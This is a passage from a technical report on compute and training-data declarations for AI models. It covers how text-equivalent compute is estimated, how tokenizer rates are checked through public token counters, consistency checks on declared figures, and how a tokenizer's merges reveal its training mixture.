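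1. **Total compute.** For A, it is 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. For B, it is 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2.6 × 10¹³) = 3.12 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 30% more.
2. **Text compute.** Without the images, B's total is also 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.
3. **Amount of text.** A processed 20 trillion × 4.5 = 90 TB and B processed 20 trillion × 3.5 = 70 TB, so A had 29% more.
4. **Multimodal ratio.** B's ratio is 6/20 = 0.3.
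5. **Text-equivalent compute.** A has no images, so its figure stays at 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. B's depends on how much text ability the images added or removed.

For the last step, the two studies from the previous section give a favorable and an unfavorable estimate:

| Assumption | B's text-equivalent compute (FLOP) | Compared with A |
|---|---|---|
| Every token counts equally | 3.12 × 10²⁵ | 30% ahead |
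| Wu and colleagues | 2.67 × 10²⁵ | 11% ahead |
| Only text counts | 2.40 × 10²⁵ | equal |
| Khandelwal and colleagues | 1.90 × 10²⁵ | 21% behind |

A more recent experiment supports a figure near the middle. In *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026), 30% of the multimodal models' training sequences were images with text. When these models had trained on the same amount of text as text-only models, their average text scores were 0.1 points lower at 1.7 billion parameters and 0.6 points lower at 4 billion. At equal compute, the text-only models led by 0.5 to 3.9 points because they had processed more text. So the images did little harm beyond taking the place of text, which is close to what we would expect if only text counted.

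The tokenizers probably matter less than the images. In the largest experiments by Limisiewicz and colleagues, models using tokenizers with 3.71 bytes per token (close to B's) and 4.57 (close to A's) needed almost the same compute to reach a given loss.

Some conclusions survive these uncertainties:

| Conclusion | Does it survive? |
|---|---|
| B used about 30% more training compute | Yes, if both developers used the same method and their errors are small |
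| A processed 29% more text | Yes |
| B is 30% ahead on text | No, since the favorable estimate is only 11% |
| A is better at text because it had more | No, since both spent the same compute on text |
| One of them is ahead on text | Undecided |

The first conclusion shows why the uncertainty field matters. If each total is accurate to within 5%, B's lead in compute is between 18% and 44%. If each is accurate only to within 30%, A might have used 3.12 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is B's declared total, and the lead could disappear. It could also disappear if one developer used the hardware method and the other used 6ND.

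The best guess is that the models are close in text ability. With Wu and colleagues' fitted exponent, an 11% lead in text-equivalent compute would lower the reducible part of the loss by about 2%, and a 21% deficit would raise it by about 5%. But the models were trained with roughly 5,000 times as much compute as the largest runs behind either estimate, so even this range is an extrapolation.

### A minimal declaration

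A developer could make the same comparison possible by publishing total compute, the share of it spent on text, and the bytes of text processed. For B, these are 3.12 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 77% and 70 TB. Multiplying the first two gives a text compute of 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the ratio of non-text to text compute is 23/77, or 0.3. A reader can then apply the range of text-equivalent compute as before.

Readers can only estimate the model's size roughly from the three numbers. If they assume that B's tokens hold between 3 and 6 bytes, they get a range of about 170 to 340 billion parameters. Adding the number of text tokens would let them calculate the size, because text compute divided by six times that number is 200 billion. Without this fourth number, though, they can't check the compute with 6ND. Developers who already publish their model's size lose nothing by including it.

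The minimal and full versions leave different errors:

| Question | Three numbers | Full declaration |
|---|---|---|
| How much compute did the training take? | Readers have to trust the total | Readers can recalculate it, probably to within about 5% |
| How much text, in English equivalent? | Up to 2.4 times too high if the text is Hindi | Within a few percent for most widely used languages |
| How much of the text was distinct? | Unknown | Stated |
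| How many images did B use? | Unknown, even from 6 trillion tokens: 1.5 billion at 4,096 tokens each, or 23 billion at 256 | Stated |
| What is B's text-equivalent compute? | 21% below to 11% above its text compute | The same range, with clues about which end is likelier |

The error in the second row could change the comparison. If a fifth of A's 90 TB were Hindi instead of English, those 18 TB would be equivalent to 7.6 TB of English at a parity of 2.37, and A's total would fall to about 80 TB. Its lead over B would shrink from 29% to 14%, and nobody could detect this from the three numbers.

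The full version helps much less with the last row. The details it gives about B's images make one end of the range more plausible, but the range is wide mainly because experiments disagree, and disclosure can't resolve that disagreement.

The full version also reveals much more about a developer's plans and data. The byte count for each language shows which markets it is preparing for, and the amount of code shows how much priority it gives programming. Heavy repetition suggests it is running short of good text. Copyright holders and competitors would learn the size of its audio and video collections from the hours declared.

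One compromise is to publish less than the regulator sees. *Smart Data Portfolios* (2025) proposes this for AI training data in general, with the public getting a range for each category's weight and the regulator getting the actual weights. Ranges needn't make comparisons much less accurate. If A stated only that Hindi made up 10% to 20% of its text, readers could still place its English equivalent between 80 and 85 TB. In the EU, the AI Office can already ask for parameters, tokens and compute, so the main additions would be text bytes and a split by modality.

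The three numbers are a good starting point for public comparisons. Adding ranges for the major languages and code would remove most of the remaining error in the estimated amount of text. The full list is worth the extra work when a decision depends on a difference of 10% or 20%.

### When the tokenizer is secret

A developer can make its token count comparable without publishing its tokenizer. It can run the tokenizer on the reference corpus and publish the number of tokens for each part. Readers need only those counts and the training mixture to convert training tokens to bytes.

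A single rate for English would overstate the amount of text by about 8% in the earlier mixture of English and code, and almost threefold in the mixture that was half Odia. A developer who wants to keep the mixture secret as well should publish the average rate on its training data, or simply the total bytes.

The reference rates are still useful in that case, because a low average could come from either the tokenizer or the text. But a developer could fit its vocabulary to the reference corpus by adding long entries for phrases common there. The tokenizer would then seem to hold more text per token than it does in training. Publishing the average alongside the reference rates makes this easier to notice.

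A rate is also a poor measure of how well a tokenizer works. Developers should mention whether their tokens can span several words, because SuperBPE, whose tokens can span words, needed more compute than ordinary byte-pair encoding to reach the same loss.

Readers can't use the bytes per token measured on the reference corpus to convert a per-token loss on other text into bits per byte. The developer has to publish the bytes per token for the test text or report the loss in bits per byte.

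### Why not declare only compute and loss?

A developer might reasonably object that total training compute and the measured loss are enough. Erben and colleagues note that compute rises with capability and cost, that developers can estimate it before training, and that outsiders such as cloud providers may be able to verify it without seeing any data. Loss shows what the compute achieved. It already reflects the tokenizer, the quality of the data and any help or harm from images, so nobody has to estimate these effects separately.

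Pachocki acknowledges that the loss figures OpenAI published give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position. Mowshowitz considers loss a good candidate for one such measure and thanks OpenAI for publishing it despite that disadvantage. Even so, readers can't learn anything about a developer's languages, code or image collections from compute and loss.

If A and B reported bits per byte on the same unseen English text, readers would know which model predicts English better without having to choose between Wu and colleagues' estimate and Khandelwal and colleagues'. Declarations should therefore include a measured loss whenever possible, and it should outweigh a prediction from token counts.

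Total compute is a weaker substitute. It puts B 30% ahead of A, although B's advantage on text is at most 11% and may be negative. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* adds that pretraining once accounted for 90–99% of training compute, but that developers now rely heavily on synthetic data, distillation (training one model on another's outputs) and later training in reasoning. Rules for counting compute often miss these. This criticism is fair, but it applies equally to pretraining token counts.

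Loss has its own problems, starting with the choice of test text. OpenAI measured 13 models on a fixed set of code from its own codebase, according to Cotra, Denain and Cunningham. Other developers can't run their models on that code, and a model trained on a lot of code could do well on it while being worse at prose. The public reference corpus works for counting tokens, but a model may have seen it in training, which would lower its loss. Developers would need a shared test text that somebody keeps out of all their training data.

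Loss can also recover before abilities do. *Apertus 1.5* reports that the models got worse at text when the developers added images and audio. The text loss eventually recovered, but benchmark scores were still down about two points. The developers accepted this drop, and the models made it up by the second stage of training. A reader who saw only the loss from the end of the first stage would have missed the drop.

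A developer can't measure the loss of a model it hasn't trained yet. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) suggests that companies tell the public or trusted partners about a large training run in advance, including the expected compute, a description of the data and the expected capabilities. If A and B did this, B's planned compute would be 30% higher than A's. Readers would need the planned bytes of text and the split by modality to know not to expect the same lead in text ability.

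## Checking a rival's figures from outside

An outsider can test a declared bytes-per-token figure for a few cents and check with a calculator whether the declared tokens, parameters and compute agree. Judging whether the amount of text is plausible and what kinds of text the training data contained takes more work. No outside check can confirm how many of the tokens came from images, audio or video.

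### Counting tokens through a public service

Developers charge by the token, so some let customers count tokens before sending a request. Anthropic documents a token-counting service that accepts messages and PDF files. Anyone can download the tokenizer for OpenAI's models. A reader can check a rival's bytes per token by counting the tokens in the reference corpus and dividing the corpus's size in bytes by that count.

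The count usually includes a few tokens that mark the start and end of a request. Subtracting the count for a short text from the count for a long one removes these markers. Playcode (2026), which sells an AI tool for building apps, used this method on several companies' models. It also counted 16 texts with Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, and the newer model's count was 2 tokens higher for every text. A different tokenizer would have changed the counts for long texts more than those for short ones, so only the markers had changed.

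Playcode also sent paid requests and found that Anthropic billed exactly the number of tokens its counter had predicted. The first round of these tests cost about $0.08.

### Anthropic's 2026 tokenizer change

In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 with a new tokenizer. Three sources then gave different figures for how many more tokens it produces:

- Anthropic stated that the same input could become roughly 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens, depending on the type of content.
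- Willison (2026), in *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*, counted the tokens in the model's system prompt, the standing instructions it gets before a conversation. The total rose from 5,039 to 7,335, or 1.46 times as many.
- Summerville, in *Opus 4.7's New Tokenizer*, reported an increase of 32% to 45% among users of OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models.

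These figures can all be right because they describe different texts. Willison later ran four more documents through the counter, and the increase ranged from almost nothing to 42%:

| Text | Sonnet 4.6 (old tokenizer) | Opus 4.7 (new tokenizer) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Declaration of Human Rights, English | 2,356 | 3,347 | 1.42 |
| The same, Spanish | 3,572 | 4,753 | 1.33 |
| The same, Chinese | 3,334 | 3,366 | 1.01 |
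| A large Python file | 44,014 | 56,118 | 1.28 |

The ratio varies even among English texts. Playcode measured 1.34 on a short piece of prose and 1.39 on its own system prompt. Anthropic's 1.35 is therefore a fair figure for typical English, though some documents exceed it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) implies the same ratio, since it equates a million tokens with roughly 555,000 words under the new tokenizer and 750,000 under the old one.

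Summerville divided Anthropic's token count by OpenRouter's and compared the median ratio before and after users switched from Opus 4.6 to 4.7. OpenRouter counts every request with a simple method of its own, in which four ordinary keyboard characters make one token and any other character is a token by itself. The ratio rose by 32% to 34% for prompts above 10,000 tokens and by 42% to 45% for shorter ones. Most Opus use on OpenRouter is programming, so the first range fits a mixture of code and English instructions. But the texts before and after the switch were not identical, so the ratio could also have changed because users gave the new model different work.

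Only plain text gives a usable figure. Willison got a ratio of just 1.08 on a 30-page PDF, but the count may include page images as well as text.

Anthropic has kept the new tokenizer in later models. *What's new in Claude Sonnet 5* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's figure that Sonnet 5 uses about 30% more tokens than Sonnet 4.6. Willison's own counts for Sonnet 5 were 5 or 6 tokens below those for Opus 4.7 on all four documents, which again suggests that only the markers changed. Anthropic says that Opus 5, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 use the Opus 4.7 tokenizer, and its *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide* confirms that Sonnet 5.5 uses the Sonnet 5 tokenizer. Anyone judging Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 or Haiku 5.5 should run the count again before relying on these ratios.

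#### What the counts mean for a declaration

Playcode's counts give these approximate numbers of characters per token, based on one sample of each kind of text:

| Text | GPT | Gemini 3 Flash models | Claude, old tokenizer | Claude, new tokenizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English prose | 4.7 | 4.6 | 4.4 | 3.3 |
| TypeScript code | 4.2 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| Python code | 3.3 | 2.8 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Chinese prose | 1.3 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

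If OpenAI and Anthropic each declared 20 trillion tokens of English prose like this sample, OpenAI's tokens would contain about 40% more text. A change of tokenizer also distorts comparisons within one company. About 133 TB of English text is 30 trillion tokens at the old rate and 40 trillion at the new one, so a rival might conclude that the developer had found a third more data.

The counts also make it unlikely that a new tokenizer caused the bend in OpenAI's loss curve. Playcode found that OpenAI's models up to GPT-6 Astra, which it tested in September 2026, still use o200k_base, the tokenizer from GPT-4o.

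This check catches a wrong bytes-per-token figure. If a rival declared 4.6 bytes per token for English and the token counter gave 3.3 on the same corpus, the rival's declared bytes of English would be 39% too high. But the check can't show how many tokens the rival trained on, or how much of the data was English. If the rival hasn't released its tokenizer, the check also relies on the rival's own token counter.

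### Checking that the numbers agree

The next check needs only the declaration. Suppose a hypothetical Rival C declares a dense model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 16 trillion text tokens and 4 trillion image tokens from 4 billion images. It puts total compute at 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 80% of it for text. A reader can test four things:

1. The tokens add up to 20 trillion.
2. 6ND is 6 × 10¹¹ × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which matches the declared total.
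3. Text is 16/20 of the tokens, or 80%, which matches its share of the compute.
4. Four trillion tokens from 4 billion images is 1,000 per image, a realistic setting.

If Rival C had declared 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP instead, the total would be 50% above 6ND. Long sequences or synthetic data could explain the excess. A total well below 6ND has fewer honest explanations. The developer might have frozen part of the model, or stated all the parameters of a mixture-of-experts model instead of only the active ones.

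An exact match between declared shares can also warrant questions. If a developer trained on long videos and declares that they made up the same share of compute as of tokens, it probably left out the extra compute that attention uses on long sequences.

In the EU, a reader can compare the declaration with the public summary of training data. If Rival C had ticked the box for under 1 million images in that summary, its 4 trillion image tokens would average more than 4 million per image, which is only possible if it used the images thousands of times.

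A public token counter helps less with images than with text, because it shows only how many tokens the finished product uses for an image. Willison's large screenshot went from 1,578 tokens with Opus 4.6 to 4,744 with Opus 4.7 because Anthropic had raised the maximum resolution, while a small image hardly changed, at 310 and 314. These counts don't show how many tokens an image took up in training.

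These tests catch slips and careless inventions. A developer who makes up one number can easily calculate the others to fit it.

#### Hardware and running time

An outsider who knows the number of chips and the length of the run can use the hardware method to estimate total training compute without the declared token count. Suppose Rival C used 10,000 chips for 40 days, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second. At full speed they could perform 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations, so a higher declared total would be impossible. At an assumed 30% to 50% of peak, the total would be between 1.0 and 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations. The declared 1.2 × 10²⁵ requires 35% of peak, which is plausible, while twice that total would require 69%, which is doubtful. The maximum also depends on the number format, because many chips run about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones.

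The range is too wide to detect a moderate omission. Without the image tokens, Rival C's total would be 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 28% of peak, which is only slightly below the assumed range. The gap would also be within the European Commission's 30% margin.

Hardware and running time also can't show how the compute was divided. Two very different datasets would keep the same chips busy for the same 40 days:

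| | Declared by Rival C | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Text tokens | 16 trillion | 12 trillion |
| Image tokens | 4 trillion | 8 trillion |
| Total compute | 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Text, at 4.5 bytes per token | 72 TB | 54 TB |
| Multimodal ratio (r) | 0.25 | 0.67 |

### Comparing declared text with public text

A third check is whether as much text exists as the developer declares. As a rough comparison, the openly available training data of Apertus 1.5 contains 17 trillion tokens. That would be about 81 TB if all the text were English and had as many bytes per token as it does with Mistral's Tekken tokenizer. Rival C's 72 TB is therefore unremarkable.

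If Rival C declared 400 TB of distinct English text, almost five times as much, a reader would have reason to ask where it came from. The figure could still be true, because developers can license text, scan books, generate synthetic text or filter web pages less strictly, and outsiders don't know how much text a developer has obtained in these ways.

The comparison works only for distinct text, because a developer can reach trillions of processed tokens by repeating a small collection.

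The check is more useful for languages with little text online. *Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used a version of OSCAR, a public collection of web text, built from a single large crawl in late 2022. Only 112 languages had at least 1 MB of text, and for many of them the researchers had to repeat the text to fill a 10 GB training set. A developer that declared 100 GB of distinct text in one of the smallest languages would need an unusual source.

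This check can't catch a developer that declares too little, since anyone can use less text than exists. That is a serious gap if the declaration feeds into a safety limit, because developers would then have a reason to understate their data.

### Inferring the mixture from a tokenizer

Hayase and colleagues found a way to estimate which kinds of text a tokenizer was trained on. They use the order of its byte-pair merges, which shows which pairs were more common in the training text.

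An invented example with two kinds of text, English and code, shows how this limits the possible mixtures. The numbers are how often each pair occurs per 1,000 bytes:

| | English | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 1 | 21 |
| Pair 2 | 9 | 1 |
| Pair 3 | 10 | 2 |
| Pair 4 | 0 | 12 |

Let a be code's share of the training text. If the tokenizer merged pair 1 when pair 2 was also available, pair 1 must have been at least as common:

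21a + (1 − a) ≥ a + 9(1 − a), so a ≥ 0.29

If it merged pair 3 when pair 4 was available, then

2a + 10(1 − a) ≥ 12a, so a ≤ 0.50

Two merges are enough to put code's share of the text between 29% and 50%. A real tokenizer has tens of thousands of merges, and each one gives one such inequality for every pair it was chosen over. An outsider has only samples of each kind of text, so some of the inequalities will conflict. Hayase and colleagues therefore look for the mixture that violates them least.

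Researchers tested the method on tokenizers they had trained on known mixtures. With ten languages, estimates of each language's share were typically off by about 0.015 percentage points. With five kinds of mostly English data, such as books and web pages, the error was about 1.3 points, because these kinds of data have most of their vocabulary in common. When the researchers used Wikipedia samples to analyze tokenizers trained on general web text, the error for ten languages rose to about 1.7 points, compared with about 12 for random guessing.

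#### How far the tokenizer's mixture differs from the model's

An accurate estimate for the tokenizer can still be a poor guide to the model, because developers may train the two on different text. Meta published the mixture for its first Llama model, so the two can be compared:

| Kind of text | Inferred for the tokenizer | Reported for the model |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 11.3% | 82% |
| Books | 23.1% | 4.5% |
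| Wikipedia | 6.7% | 4.5% |
| Academic papers | 8% | 2.5% |

The inferred figures cover only English, with other languages counted separately, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. But this difference would tend to lower the inferred share of books, which is still five times the reported share. Hayase and colleagues suspect that Meta trained the tokenizer mainly on books because books use more standard vocabulary. The method may also overestimate the share of books. It found at least 7% books for every tokenizer they studied, including 15% for GPT-2's, although OpenAI had built that model's data from web pages.

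Llama 3's tokenizer could also mislead a rival about the model's training data. Meta copied the first 100,000 merges from GPT-3.5's tokenizer and added 27,744 of its own. The copied merges reflect OpenAI's choice of text. The new ones come from text that was 48.5% non-English, but Meta reported only that more than 5% of the model's training data was non-English. A rival who took 48.5% as the model's non-English share could have overestimated it almost tenfold.

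Developers also keep using old tokenizers after changing their models' training data. GPT-4o's tokenizer was trained on text estimated to be 39% non-English, and GPT-6 Astra still used it more than two years later. The estimate can't show what OpenAI added to its training data in between.

Estimating the mix of data a tokenizer was trained on requires its merge list, which a token-counting service doesn't provide. Anthropic released the tokenizer for Claude 1 and 2, and Hayase and colleagues estimate that 57.5% of that tokenizer's training text was code, but the company hasn't released its later tokenizers. Merge lists also contain no information about images, audio or video. The method is best for finding discrepancies to ask about. If a rival declares almost no code but its tokenizer was trained mostly on code, the rival should be able to explain why.

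### What outsiders can't verify

The largest gap in these checks is the division of tokens by modality. In the Rival C example, a developer could report either column and pass every check above. Testing the finished model on text wouldn't show which column is correct, because better text could make up for having a quarter less of it. It is just as hard to check how many times a developer repeated its data, or what share of its image tokens were scanned pages.

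Someone with access to the training records could answer most of these questions. Records of the data used at each step would show how many tokens of each kind the model received and how often they were repeated. A sample of the data would show whether the developer had labelled it correctly.

Without that access, an outsider may mistake an honest difference in counting for misreporting:

| Apparent problem | Possible honest reason | Figure that would settle it |
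|---|---|---|
| Token count rises by a third without new sources | New tokenizer | Bytes of text for both models |
| Compute implies far more tokens than the EU summary | Repeated data, which the summary apparently counts once | Processed and distinct tokens |
| Declared bytes per token is 13% above the measured figure | A different English corpus | The rate on the reference corpus |
| Text count is higher than a rival's for similar data | Captions and transcripts counted as text | Text tokens within the multimodal data |
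| Compute is 40% above 6ND | An estimate from hardware | Both estimates |

These differences can also combine. If the two methods differ by a factor of 1.4 and attention adds another 8%, a hardware estimate would be about 1.5 times 6ND. Rival C could therefore declare 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for a run whose 6ND estimate is 1.2 × 10²⁵ without misreporting anything.
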